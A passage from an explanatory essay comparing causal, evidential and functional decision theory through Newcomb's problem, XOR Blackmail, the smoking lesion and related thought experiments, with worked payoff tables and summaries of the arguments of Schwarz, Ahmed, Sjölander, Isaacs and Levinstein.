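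Yudkowsky and Soares also compare the causal theorist's reasoning to imagining that a calculator displays the wrong sum while working properly. Schwarz rejects the comparison in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He argues that when a CDT agent considers taking one box, she pictures herself deciding to take it, not her body taking it while her decision function returns "two boxes". She holds only the forecast fixed, so she imagines a situation in which the predictor has made a mistake, as this predictor does once in 100 times.

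The advice of the friend behind the glass relies on a principle that does not mention causes, so it may seem to support the causal side better than dominance does. It seems sensible to do what somebody who shares your aims and knows more than you would recommend whatever she saw, but only if what she sees does not depend on what you do. A friend who foresaw the student's exam result in a crystal ball would tell him not to study, whichever result she saw, but he should ignore her because the result depends on whether he studies.

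The causal theorist must therefore claim that the contents of the box do not depend on the choice in any way that should matter to the chooser. Dominance adds no support for this claim, but it is very plausible on its own, because the friend, unlike the fortune-teller, is looking at banknotes that are already on the table. Many people find it at least as appealing as the thought that a reliable forecast must match the choice.

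### A good disposition and a rational act

Defenders of two-boxing need to explain why one-boxing attracts so many sensible people. They say these people confuse a disposition worth having with an act worth doing. It is useful to be someone the predictor expects to take one box, but once she has made her forecast, taking only one box gains you nothing.

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce imagines a conversation between Irene, who left the $1,000 and is rich, and Rachel, who took it and is not. Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich too. Rachel answers that the predictor correctly identified her as someone who takes the money, so she had good reason to believe that the million was not there and that $1,000 was the most she could get. When Irene presses her, Rachel admits that she wishes she were like Irene. But she is wishing for Irene's options. Irene had a choice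 between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while Rachel had a choice between nothing and $1,000. Rachel can envy Irene's options and still think that Irene chose the worse one.

The philosopher David Gauthier is associated with the opposite view, that acting on a disposition is rational if the disposition is rational to have. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, an online essay that sets out Derek Parfit's arguments against Gauthier, begins with cases in which being irrational benefits a person. Suppose a demon scans people's brains and tortures everyone whose reasoning meets a minimal standard. You would have every reason to want to reason badly, but your reasoning would still be bad.

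Parfit's best-known case, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), involves action as well as thought. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily and wildly irrational, and he begs the robber to kill his children because he loves them. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has less reason to carry them out. It was rational for the man to take the drug, even though what he does under its influence is irrational.

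Newcomb's problem differs from the robbery in a way that helps FDT. The drug protects the man by making him behave so madly in general that threats cannot influence him. The predictor rewards a disposition to take one box, which need not lead the agent to do anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents may not control which decision procedure they run, but that it is much less plausible that they don't control what they do. A causal theorist can agree that the agent controls her act, but reply that the predictor has already set the contents of the boxes based on its forecast.

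Yudkowsky and Soares also object that a CDT agent who could change how she makes choices would stop following CDT in future Newcomb-like problems, just as she would pay to commit herself to taking one box. She would still follow it in any problem where the predictor had already made the forecast. They expect an agent who follows the correct theory to choose to keep following it, and they refuse to call a procedure rational if its followers would abandon it at the first opportunity. Burgess and, according to them, Joyce in conversation accept that a rational agent may be inconsistent over time in this way.

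But for any decision theory, there are situations in which an agent who follows it would want to stop. If the demon tortured everybody who followed FDT, an FDT agent would want to stop following it too. The objection has force only if Newcomb's predictor does something different from the demon.

### Two hundred players

The argument for one-boxing that most people find hardest to dismiss is that one-boxers get rich. In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a one-boxer called Erica and a two-boxer called Chloe talk after playing a game with a 90% reliable predictor. Erica has won a million dollars and Chloe has won a thousand. Erica explains that one-boxing had a much higher expected value, and Chloe objects that she was better off taking both boxes whatever the prediction had been.

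Both sides can cite figures from a larger group to support their case. Suppose 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers play, and the predictor is right about exactly 99 people in each group.

| | Box was full | Box was empty | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 one-boxers | 99 people get $1,000,000 | 1 person gets $0 | $990,000 |
| 100 two-boxers | 1 person gets $1,001,000 | 99 people get $1,000 | $11,000 |

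On average, the one-boxers have $979,000 more than the two-boxers. Yet two-boxing paid $1,000 more than one-boxing among the 100 people who faced a full box, and also among the 100 who faced an empty one. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. It can happen when two groups are distributed very differently between good and bad circumstances.

A causal decision theorist thinks we should judge choices by comparing people who had the same amount of money in front of them, just as we should judge doctors by comparing patients who were equally ill when they arrived. A hospital that takes the most serious cases may have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if it saves more of the patients at every level of illness. Similarly, the two-boxers did badly because nearly all of them started with an empty box, and each still made $1,000 more than she would have by one-boxing. Gallow's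 Chloe eventually decides that rationality is measured by how much wealth people's choices create in the long run, rather than how much they end up with. By that standard, the two-boxers create $100,000 in total and the one-boxers create nothing.

An FDT advocate replies that the two-boxers were not unlucky, because the predictor left those 99 boxes empty after foreseeing that their owners would take both. The doctors' skill, in contrast, is not what makes their patients arrive sicker. Comparing only people with equally full boxes removes the main effect of being a two-boxer, much as comparing only patients who were equally healthy after taking a drug would hide the drug's benefit.

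Both comparisons are legitimate. The box was filled after the disposition existed but before the act, so we should hold its contents fixed to measure what the act contributed, but let them vary to measure what the disposition contributed. We cannot determine from the table whether a theory of rational choice ought to assess the act or the disposition.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, also from 1981, Lewis had the two-boxers answer the taunt in his title by saying that there were no millions for them to take when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He quoted Gibbard and Harper's moral that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality richly, irrational people will get rich. Lewis preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" them, so that nobody would think the irrational act causes the reward. He also asked whether one-boxers have to accept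 this moral or can consistently deny it.

It seems that one-boxers can deny it, at least if they follow EDT. They value an act by what people who perform it get on average, provided the statistics are accurate and apply to the agent. So in a single choice, people who perform the act that EDT calls rational are on average no poorer than those who perform the alternative. A two-boxer who points to irrational people getting rich relies on a standard of irrationality that one-boxers reject.

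Yudkowsky and Soares make the success argument more personal by imagining a beloved daughter. They say people on all sides could agree that it would be wonderful news if she turned out to follow FDT, because FDT agents get more of what they want. They also say it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from her in case she learned the correct theory and did worse. But a causal theorist can admit that she would hide the books from her own daughter, just as she could hide logic textbooks in a world where the demon tortured good reasoners. CDT itself may advise her to raise a one-boxer, because what she teaches her daughter will influence future predictions.

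### Which problems are fair

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a rule that tells an agent to pick whichever act comes first in the alphabet. The rule is usually terrible, but its followers will do very well if a predictor rewards them and punishes everyone else. Nobody would conclude that alphabetical choice is rational. A causal theorist can say that Newcomb's predictor likewise rewards irrationality, and that one-boxers succeed only because its rewards are just as arbitrary. To answer this charge, FDT's defenders have to show how Newcomb's predictor differs from the one that rewards alphabetical choice.

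The first predictor, however, rewards people for *how* they choose, so someone who picked the same act for another reason would get nothing, whereas Newcomb's predictor rewards anyone it expects to take one box, whatever their reason. An earlier online essay, *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, makes the same distinction with a similar alphabetical example. Yudkowsky and Soares add that we already know from other problems that the alphabetical rule is bad, so we can dismiss its success in this one. They think dismissing FDT in the same way would beg the question, because the dispute is about whether one-boxing is rational.

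Informally, they call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair. A mind reader who pays $1,000,000 to people because they follow EDT is unfair, and so is one who pays people in one problem for what they would do in another. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can win everywhere, since somebody can always decide to punish those who follow it. They claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals in every fair problem they have been able to construct. (Critics have since proposed counterexamples, including a case called Bomb.)

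They also admit that they cannot define fairness formally, and give an example that shows why. Suppose you and a copy of an FDT agent must each press one of two buttons, and you get $1,000 if you press a different button from the copy. Your reward depends only on which button you press, so the game seems to pass the informal test. Yet an FDT agent whose choice matches her copy's always loses, while a CDT or EDT agent might win.

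Yudkowsky and Soares regard this as unfair to the FDT agent. They suggest comparing her result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of a *CDT* agent. That seems reasonable in this game, but they don't know how to find the matching problem in general, or whether one always exists. Until somebody works that out, the claim that FDT wins every fair problem is hard to test, because when FDT loses in a problem, its defenders may consider that problem unfair.

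Schwarz thinks that the informal definition of a fair problem favours FDT. It requires the outcome to depend on the agent's behaviour, and each side understands "depend" differently. If evidential dependence counts, EDT will often do better than FDT. A causal theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is not fair, because the agent's winnings depend partly on what is in the opaque box, which she cannot control. Schwarz accepts that, on one reading of the definition, FDT agents do better over time in many fair problems, though not all. But he thinks that only someone who already accepted FDT would choose that reading.

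### What counts as doing well

Schwarz also disputes that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on how we count. In Newcomb's problem, CDT does better if we take people who already face a particular decision and ask which available act would pay them more. FDT does better if we count its effect on which decisions people face. Schwarz compares this second method to the question an engineer faces when building an agent to do well over its lifetime. He accepts that the question is sensible, but says the answer depends on the agent's surroundings, and that it would be foolish to build an FDT agent for a world where such agents are punished.

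He further objects that FDT considers more than the agent's own disposition. In a case he calls Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, the man would probably never have been born. FDT therefore recommends that he have children and be miserable, while a man in the same position who followed CDT would have none and live happily.

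One reader commented on Schwarz's post that the story is incoherent, because every father in the line must have had children for the same reason, and the line has to start somewhere. Schwarz replied that he had not meant the father's reasoning to match the son's with certainty, and that he could not see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in this case.

Procreation is awkward for FDT because there is no obvious way to draw up the table of 200 players. We can count the people who get empty boxes in Newcomb's problem, but the people who lose most in Procreation are never born. We can interview only people who exist, and among them the followers of CDT are happier. An FDT advocate would have to count possible people as losers, which is much stranger than taking an average.

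Even where FDT agents earn more, Schwarz thinks another kind of agent might do equally well. In his version of the twins' dilemma, each twin serves five years in prison if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. Suppose each twin minds the other's time in prison as much as her own. If her twin stays silent, they serve two years in total if she stays silent too, and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, they serve ten years in total either way. Silence therefore dominates confession, and CDT recommends it. Evolution could have favoured cooperation by making people care about each other, without giving them a new decision theory.

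A caring CDT agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. This doesn't trouble Schwarz, because he thinks such situations practically never arise, although Neal's more realistic predictors give some reason to doubt that claim. The proposal also changes the question, because the twins in the original problem care only about themselves. It shows that CDT agents with other desires can get the benefits of cooperation, but it doesn't settle what the selfish twins should do.

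In a January 2019 comment, Schwarz said he preferred to judge a decision theory by its results over a wide range of decisions, "no matter how these problems came about". He did not think average success across a population was the right test. He thought selfish CDT agents generally do better by his standard, but conceded that he could not prove it was the better one. FDT's defenders would object to the quoted phrase, because they think how a problem came about may depend on how the agent would respond to it.

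### An evolutionary contest

Topper hoped to settle by experiment, rather than by argument, whether it is rational to leave the $1,000. He put FDT and CDT agents into simulated populations in which high earners reproduce and low earners die off. He left out EDT because of its known problems and its unpopularity.

His first game is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate and agents who always defect. The defectors play as CDT agents would. Before choosing, each player receives a signal about the other's type, which is right 90% of the time. The FDT agents work out that they should cooperate with apparent FDT agents and defect against everyone else. In the first generation, they average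 6.8, while the defectors average 6.1 and the unconditional cooperators average 3.1.

FDT agents eventually took over. They did so even when they started as a small minority, provided that random mutation occasionally added more of them. When the signal was right 60% of the time or less, cooperating did not benefit them, so they defected too and had no advantage. They began to win when it was right about 65% of the time.

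This result depends heavily on the simulation having no agents who give off the same signals as an FDT agent and then defect. Suppose one such impostor joined the starting population. She would get 4 from each defector and 10 from each cooperator. FDT agents would cooperate with her 90% of the time, so she would average 9.4 against them. Overall she would earn 7.8, which is more than the FDT agents do. Topper's results show that agents who can recognise each other can profit from cooperating, but they don't show that FDT would survive among agents who can fake the signal.

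The second game is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor adds the large prize if she forecasts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave the small one. With prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an FDT agent expects 9,910 and a CDT agent expects 1,100. FDT spread so fast that it made no difference after 200 generations whether the population had started with any FDT agents at all. With random prizes and a random accuracy above 50%, FDT quickly took over in three runs out of six. (When the predictor is too weak or the prizes are too similar, an FDT agent takes both boxes as well.)

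In the third game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and tries to guess two-thirds of the average. A third of the players choose at random. In the first round, the FDT agents guess 21.05, which is exactly right, and the CDT agents guess 23.68. But Topper designed his CDT agents to ignore what other CDT agents would guess, a simplification he calls rather shallow. CDT does not require this, because an agent can predict other people's guesses without thinking that she influences them. If both kinds of agent forecast everyone correctly, they would all guess 20 and be right.

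The transparent-box game is the closest to the original dispute, and its simulation only repeats the arithmetic of the 200 players. A causal decision theorist would have predicted the same winner, since she already accepted that one-boxers receive more money. She denies that this shows they chose well, and breeding agents according to their winnings presupposes that it does.

### Scoring a theory by giving it to everyone

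Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers on both sides say one theory does better than another without defining "better". His definition scores a theory *d* by E(U(d)), the average utility people would get if a legislator made everyone follow *d*, perhaps through education.

To calculate the score, Sjölander describes a problem as a set of equations, each showing how one variable results from its causes and from chance. One of the variables is the decision theory a person follows, and imposing a theory means applying Pearl's "do" operation to that variable.

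He then proves some general results, assuming that a theory's followers have accurate beliefs about whatever they need to consider to follow it, and that the theory affects people's utility only through their acts. Under both assumptions, CDT scores at least as well as any theory under which everyone acts alike. EDT is such a theory under the first assumption.

A new theory that Sjölander calls personal decision theory scores at least as well as every other theory. It tells each person to do what would be best for her in particular, whereas he defines CDT as telling her to do what would be best on average. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% not smoking. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and only 60% get the better outcome, whereas everyone gets it if they all follow personal decision theory. Many causal theorists would probably say that they meant this by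 CDT all along, and Sjölander suspects so too.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may detect which theory a person follows and fill the box accordingly. The theory then affects people's winnings before they act. With the usual prizes, the score of a theory is

$1,000 × P(two-boxing) + $1,000,000 × (1 − P(forecast of two-boxing)),

where both probabilities are those that would result from imposing the theory. Sjölander uses Δ for the difference that the theory makes to the forecast, which is the chance of a two-boxing forecast if everyone follows CDT minus the chance if everyone follows EDT. CDT has the higher score when Δ is less than the small prize divided by the large one, here 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point.

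| Chance of a two-boxing forecast | Score of EDT | Score of CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 1% under EDT, 99% under CDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% under either theory | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The predictor in the first row studies how people think, while the one in the second looks only at facts such as age, sex and education. The second predictor's forecasts may still be accurate in the existing population if education influences which theory people follow, and in that case EDT recommends taking one box. But if the legislator changed everyone's theory, her forecasts would stay the same and the one-boxers would merely lose $1,000 each.

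Sjölander does not score FDT by name. He assumes that theories that always recommend the same act also lead to the same forecasts, so any theory that has everyone take one box gets EDT's score. An FDT agent would take one box in the first row, where the forecast depends on how she decides. In the second row, she should take both, because a different output from her decision function would not have changed her age or schooling. If she is right about what the forecast depends on in each row, FDT gets the higher score in both, while EDT and CDT each get it in only one.

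This is probably the best formal support for the claim that FDT agents do better. It supposes nothing impossible, so a causal decision theorist can accept it. The legislator acts before the predictor does, and her policy helps to cause the forecasts. If she follows CDT herself, she should teach everyone to take one box whenever Δ is above the threshold. She could still take both boxes herself if she faced them after the predictor had left.

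### A causal argument for one box

Wolfgang Spohn thinks that a causal decision theorist inside the room should take one box too. In a 2012 paper, he argued that the usual causal models of Newcomb's problem treat the act as the agent's intervention and ignore what causes it. Spohn includes the agent's decision situation, meaning the beliefs, desires and intentions from which she acts, as a cause of the act. The predictor also responds to this situation, so it causes both the choice and the prediction.

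An agent who reflects on her own situation can use this larger model. Spohn argues that if she then simplifies it by leaving out her decision situation, she should treat her act as the cause of that situation's effects, including the forecast. In the simplified model, one-boxing has the higher causal expected value. He does not claim that anything travels backwards in time.

Spohn's proposal resembles FDT, since in both cases the agent considers a change in something that affects both her act and the forecast. For Spohn, this is an ordinary mental state that could have been different, so he avoids the problem of supposing that a mathematical function had a different output. But he has to explain why the agent may treat that state as still open. If the predictor examined her yesterday, the state that influenced the forecast existed yesterday, and a conventional causal theorist will say that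 it is now as settled as the contents of the box.

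## The evidential alternative that correlation is reason enough

An EDT agent takes one box because people who take one box nearly always find it full, and she cooperates with her twin because twins nearly always choose alike. She doesn't have to treat her earlier state of mind as still open, as Spohn's agent does, or suppose that a mathematical function had a different output, as an FDT agent does. She needs only conditional probabilities, which she can estimate from records of past games, whereas nobody knows how an FDT agent should learn all the arrows in her graph. A reader drawn to FDT by Newcomb's problem and the twins may wonder whether EDT would do just as well.

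### Ahmed's case for EDT

Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) is a book-length defense of EDT. In the preface, he calls causality "a pointless superstition". According to Weirich's (2015) review of the book, Ahmed argues that EDT gives rational advice and is simpler than CDT, because an EDT agent can choose without knowing what causes what. If knowledge of causes never improves her choices, a theory of choice can leave causes out.

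Schwarz, who favours CDT, agrees in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality* that EDT has the advantage of being conceptually simpler. But he denies that CDT needs a special metaphysics of causation. On the version he prefers, the agent considers what would be the case if she chose each option. He also rejects Ahmed's complaint that CDT is harder to apply. Ahmed starts from an agent's preferences about which claims would be good news, which makes EDT easy to state. CDT would be just as easy to state if we started from preferences about what it would be good to have true.

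EDT's simplicity would matter little if its advice were bad, so Ahmed relies mainly on particular cases. In Betting on the Past, Alice is confident that the past determines her choice and that the choice is still free. She must take one of two bets on P, the claim that the past was in a state that would cause her to take the second bet.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes the first bet | Wins $10 | Loses $1 |
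| Alice takes the second bet | Wins $1 | Loses $10 |

If she takes the second bet, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes the first, P is false and she loses $1. An EDT agent therefore takes the second. A CDT agent takes the first, because it is $9 better whether or not P is true and she cannot affect the past. Ahmed thinks intuition clearly favours the second bet. Weirich replies for the causal side that this is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who never errs, so anyone who would take both boxes from such a predictor can take the first bet too. (An FDT agent would presumably side with Ahmed, since what a given past leads her to do depends on what her decision function returns.)

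Causal theorists complain that one-boxers knowingly give up $1,000, and Ahmed uses another case to turn this complaint back on them. In his Newcomb-Insurance problem, the transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor forecast one-boxing. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent bets on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The table shows the combined payoffs from both stages.

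| | Forecast was one-boxing | Forecast was two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, then bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, then bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, then bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, then bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

A CDT agent who expects to take both boxes also expects the predictor to have foreseen it. She takes both, bets that the forecast was right, and ends up with $25. Yet she knows that taking one box and betting against the forecast would have given her $75, whatever the forecast was. An EDT agent takes one box, bets that the forecast was right, and usually leaves with $125.

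Weirich answers that an agent directly controls only her current choice, so a causal theorist can apply the complaint to single choices and not to sequences. This reply is consistent, but it weakens the complaint, which seemed to rest on the idea that nobody should knowingly settle for less money, as the CDT agent does here.

### The tickle defence

Eells's tickle defence, which lets an EDT agent smoke in the smoking lesion problem, relies on the assumptions that the lesion makes people smoke only by changing what they want or believe, and that the agent knows what she wants and believes.

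Suppose 80% of people with a certain craving have the lesion, and the agent notices this craving in herself. Before she decides, she should think it 80% likely that she has the lesion. Among people with the same craving, smokers and abstainers have the lesion equally often, so she learns nothing more about the lesion by choosing to smoke. Her chance of avoiding cancer is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.99, or 20.6%, whether or not she smokes. With the earlier payoffs, refraining is worth $206,000 and smoking $207,000, so she smokes.

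The defence may prove too much. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* that Eells also applied it to Newcomb's problem, arguing that the agent's beliefs and desires cause both her act and the forecast. If she can feel which choice they incline her towards, her act gives her no further evidence about the forecast, and she may as well take both boxes. Richard Jeffrey later required that a choice be "ratifiable", meaning that it must still look best on the supposition that the agent has settled on it. This also leads to two-boxing, because if she supposes that she has settled on one box, the million is probably there and taking both boxes looks better.

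Anyone who likes EDT because it recommends one-boxing therefore needs the tickle defence to work for the lesion and fail for the predictor. There is some reason to think it does both. Two people who want money equally may still reason differently about the boxes, and a predictor who follows their reasoning will make different forecasts. The agent cannot learn the forecast just by noticing that she wants money, so her decision is still evidence about it.

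### The Cosmic Ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares think that EDT agents have a deeper problem that knowing their desires better would not fix. In their Cosmic Ray problem, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she otherwise would, and if she learns that this happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Then if she takes the $100, a ray has probably struck her, and she will be $900 worse off after the check-up. So she takes the $1. This makes her belief accurate, because she takes the $100 only when a ray makes her. CDT and FDT agents would ignore the correlation and take the $100, which would show that the belief was false.

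EDT favours the $1 only if the agent is almost certain that she will mean to take it. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she must think the chance that she will mean to take the $100 is below about nine in a million. If she put that chance at 1%, taking the $100 would be almost no evidence of a ray, and she would take it. An evidential theorist can fairly ask how a sensible person became so certain that she would choose the smaller bill. But Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that, once she is certain, EDT gives her no reason to stop choosing it.

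She might also avoid the problem by evaluating her decisions instead of her movements. If the ray only jerks her arm, *deciding* to take the $100 is not evidence that a ray hit her, even if finding the $100 in her hand would be. This does not help if the ray hits earlier and changes the decision itself.

### XOR Blackmail

A case published by Soares and Benja Fallenstein in 2015 does not depend on strange beliefs about oneself. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A greedy predictor, known to be honest, finds out whether the rumour is true and works out how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of the following holds:

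- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter;
- the house has termites, and she will not pay on receiving it.

The letter explains this rule, and the predictor makes no mistakes. The case is called XOR Blackmail, after "exclusive or", which means one or the other but not both. In Yudkowsky's *termite dilemma*, the letter adds that the predictor did not put the termites there. Yudkowsky objects that people would not normally call this blackmail.

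When the letter arrives, an owner who follows EDT compares two outcomes. If she pays, she has no termites and loses $1,000, and if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. She therefore pays. The tickle defence does not change her decision, because no hidden desire is producing the correlation. Even if she knows her own mind perfectly and is sure that she is about to pay, paying still looks better to her.

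Now consider the same owner before any letter comes, when the chance of termites is 10%.

| | Termites (10%) | No termites (90%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| She would pay if a letter came | No letter; loses $1,000,000 | Letter; loses $1,000 | $100,900 |
| She would refuse if a letter came | Letter; loses $1,000,000 | No letter; loses nothing | $100,000 |

Being willing to pay costs her $900 on average and leaves the termites exactly as likely. It only changes who receives letters, from owners with termites to owners without them. (*Cheating Death in Damascus* makes the difference $1,000, because its formula charges a payer even when no letter comes.)

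CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay, but for different reasons. A CDT agent thinks that if she had paid, the letter would still have come and the house would be no better, even if that means a perfect predictor had made a mistake. An FDT agent with termites thinks that if she were someone who paid, she would not have received the letter but would still have had termites.

### Two ways to answer the letter

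An evidential theorist can insist that paying is right once the letter has come. Suppose 1,000 owners would pay and 1,000 would refuse. Letters go to 900 of the payers, none of whom has termites, and to 100 of the refusers, all of whom do. Among owners who get letters, then, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $1,000,000 each. One-boxers who ask two-boxers why they aren't rich seem to have little reason to ignore these figures. Levinstein and Soares themselves expect some readers to be tempted to pay.

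This comparison leaves out everyone who didn't get a letter. Counting everyone, the 1,000 payers lose a total of $100.9 million and the 1,000 refusers lose $100 million. A disposition to pay helps explain why an owner without termites gets a letter, just as a disposition to two-box helps explain why someone faces an empty box. Evidential theorists who object when two-boxers compare only people with equally full boxes can't easily justify comparing only people who got letters.

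The alternative is to keep the evidential formula but choose a policy before observing anything. For each policy, the agent works out how well she should expect to do given that she has it, using her probabilities from before the letter. Her policy is not evidence about termites, so her expected results are the averages in the table, and she chooses to refuse. She then sticks to that policy when the letter arrives. An ordinary EDT agent would pay up to $900 beforehand to bind herself to refuse, but this agent doesn't need to bind herself.

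Choosing policies also solves another problem for EDT. In Isaacs and Levinstein's Optional Newcomb, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1. An ordinary EDT agent knows that she would take both boxes after looking, whatever she saw, and that a good predictor would therefore have left the opaque box empty. So she pays the $1 to avoid looking. An agent who had already adopted the policy of taking one box, even after seeing the million, would not need to pay.

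### What is wrong with managing the news

Lewis said that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong example, because philosophers still disagree about whether one-boxing is a mistake, and because agents can take one box without managing the news.

Isaacs and Levinstein call whatever an agent cannot influence "upstream". An EDT agent lets her act change the probabilities she assigns to upstream facts, while CDT and FDT agents do not. But the forecast isn't upstream for an FDT agent, so she takes one box without treating her act as a good omen. An agent who follows Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010) also takes one box, but for a different reason. Roughly, she does whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to at the beginning of her life.

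Isaacs and Levinstein therefore want a case in which an EDT agent does something plainly foolish that the rival theories would not recommend. Kidnappers privately toss a fair coin. They will free their prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. Before either happens, John spends two rounds in a cell, and in each round a light flashes red or green. The light is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the light to be red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory. John now sees a red light. He does not know which round it is, but he is sure that he makes the same choice every time he sees red.

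It helps to count the flashes that 200 such prisoners would see, with 100 coins landing heads and 100 tails.

| | Red flashes seen by prisoners who will be tortured | Red flashes seen by prisoners who will go free | Share seen by prisoners who will be tortured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pays | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Everybody pays | 189 | 29 | 86.7% |

The captors torture 100 prisoners whether or not the prisoners pay. But when everybody pays, red flashes are more common, so seeing one is slightly weaker evidence of torture. John's chance of torture, given that he sees red, is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he doesn't. He dreads torture far more than he minds losing a dollar, so according to EDT, he should pay.

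This calculation can depend on what a person learns when he doesn't know where he is in time, which philosophers disagree about. On one view, John learns only that he sees red at least once. His chance of torture would then be about 84% whether he pays or not, so he would keep his dollar. Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which makes one round's light bright and the other's dim, so that no two flashes look alike. They argue that every major view then gives the figures in the table.

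The "Why ain'cha rich?" argument counts against EDT here. Prisoners who pay are tortured just as often as those who don't, and they are poorer. Isaacs and Levinstein compare these prisoners to a migraine sufferer who gets a warning before each attack and pays for extra false warnings so that each one will be less alarming. They prefer John's case to XOR Blackmail because it requires no exotic predictor, only John's knowledge of his own behavior, and because he tampers directly with his source of news.

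This case is convincing against ordinary EDT, but not against an evidential agent who chooses policies. Before the first flash, John's chance of torture is 50% whichever policy he has, and a policy of paying can only cost him money. In both this case and XOR Blackmail, EDT gives bad advice because the agent updates on an observation and then treats her act as evidence about what led to it. CDT agents avoid this mistake by not treating the act as evidence, and policy-choosing EDT agents avoid it by choosing before they observe.

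### What remains of the case for FDT

An EDT agent who chooses policies and an FDT agent both take one box, cooperate with their twins, buy the coin that Death cannot predict, ignore the termite letter and keep John's dollar. Yudkowsky and Soares mention in a note that their preferred version of FDT also chooses policies, but this gives it no advantage over an EDT that does the same. Most of the famous cases therefore give no reason to prefer FDT to this kind of EDT, which does not need a graph of logical dependencies.

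The two can still disagree when a policy correlates with something that does not depend on the agent's decision function, because choosing before any observation does not remove such a correlation. *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses an example from Joyce called Murder Lesion. An agent could improve life in her country by shooting a despot, but 20% of people have a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot and makes them miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot, compared with one in ten without it. Shooters without the lesion always hit. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30 and not shooting 0.

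Two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so on EDT shooting is worth (2/3) × (−30) + (1/3) × 10, or about −16.7, and the agent should not shoot. Levinstein and Soares say that FDT's answer depends on details the story leaves out. In the version they work through, some people shoot or hold back automatically, and only the rest act on their deliberation. FDT then recommends shooting, because the agent's deliberation does not affect whether she has the lesion. Her chance of having it stays at the ordinary 20%, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2.

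Levinstein and Soares accept that people who shoot may do worse on average than people who don't, but attribute this to factors outside FDT's control. An evidential theorist will notice that two-boxers say something very similar about their empty boxes. Levinstein and Soares think the cases differ because the agent's deliberation affects the forecast but not the lesion. In their version, however, an agent who could tell that she was deliberating, and not acting automatically, would know that her chance of having the lesion was only 20%, so EDT would also recommend shooting. As with the smoking lesion, the theories disagree only if she doesn't know something about herself that people can often notice.

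Unlike an evidential agent, an FDT agent can also still evaluate an option that she is certain not to take, provided she has the arrows in her graph. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a version of FDT that would do without the arrows. It would have the agent choose the a that maximises

E[V | FDT(P, x) = a].

Here x is what she has observed, and the formula no longer contains "do". The agent conditions on the mathematical fact that her decision function returns a, just as an ordinary EDT agent conditions on her act. A cosmic ray that jerked her arm towards the wrong bill would change her act but not the function's output, so choosing the $100 would not be evidence of a ray. The predictor's forecast would still vary with the output, because what a function returns is excellent evidence of what a good model of it returns.

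This formula requires probabilities conditional on false mathematical statements, such as the chance that the box is full given that a function returned "two boxes" when it in fact returns "one box". Nobody has yet defined these probabilities satisfactorily, though some functional decision theorists hope that work on counterpossibles will make the formula usable. An agent who used the evidential formula would also have to count every correlation with her function's output, even accidental ones, so Lewis's complaint about managing the news could apply again.

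## Which predictors and other reasoners a decision bears on

An FDT agent considers some correlations with her choice and ignores others. She would give up smoking in the smoking lesion problem if she considered all of them, and would take both boxes from a predictor who retraces her reasoning if she considered only those that her act causes. Most ways of forecasting a choice fall somewhere between a lesion and a perfect model, so FDT's advice in realistic cases depends on which correlations it counts.

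### Eye colour and an appointment book

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and a blue-eyed FDT agent knows how the predictor makes forecasts. The agent's eyes would be blue, and the prediction the same, whatever her decision function returned, so she takes both boxes.

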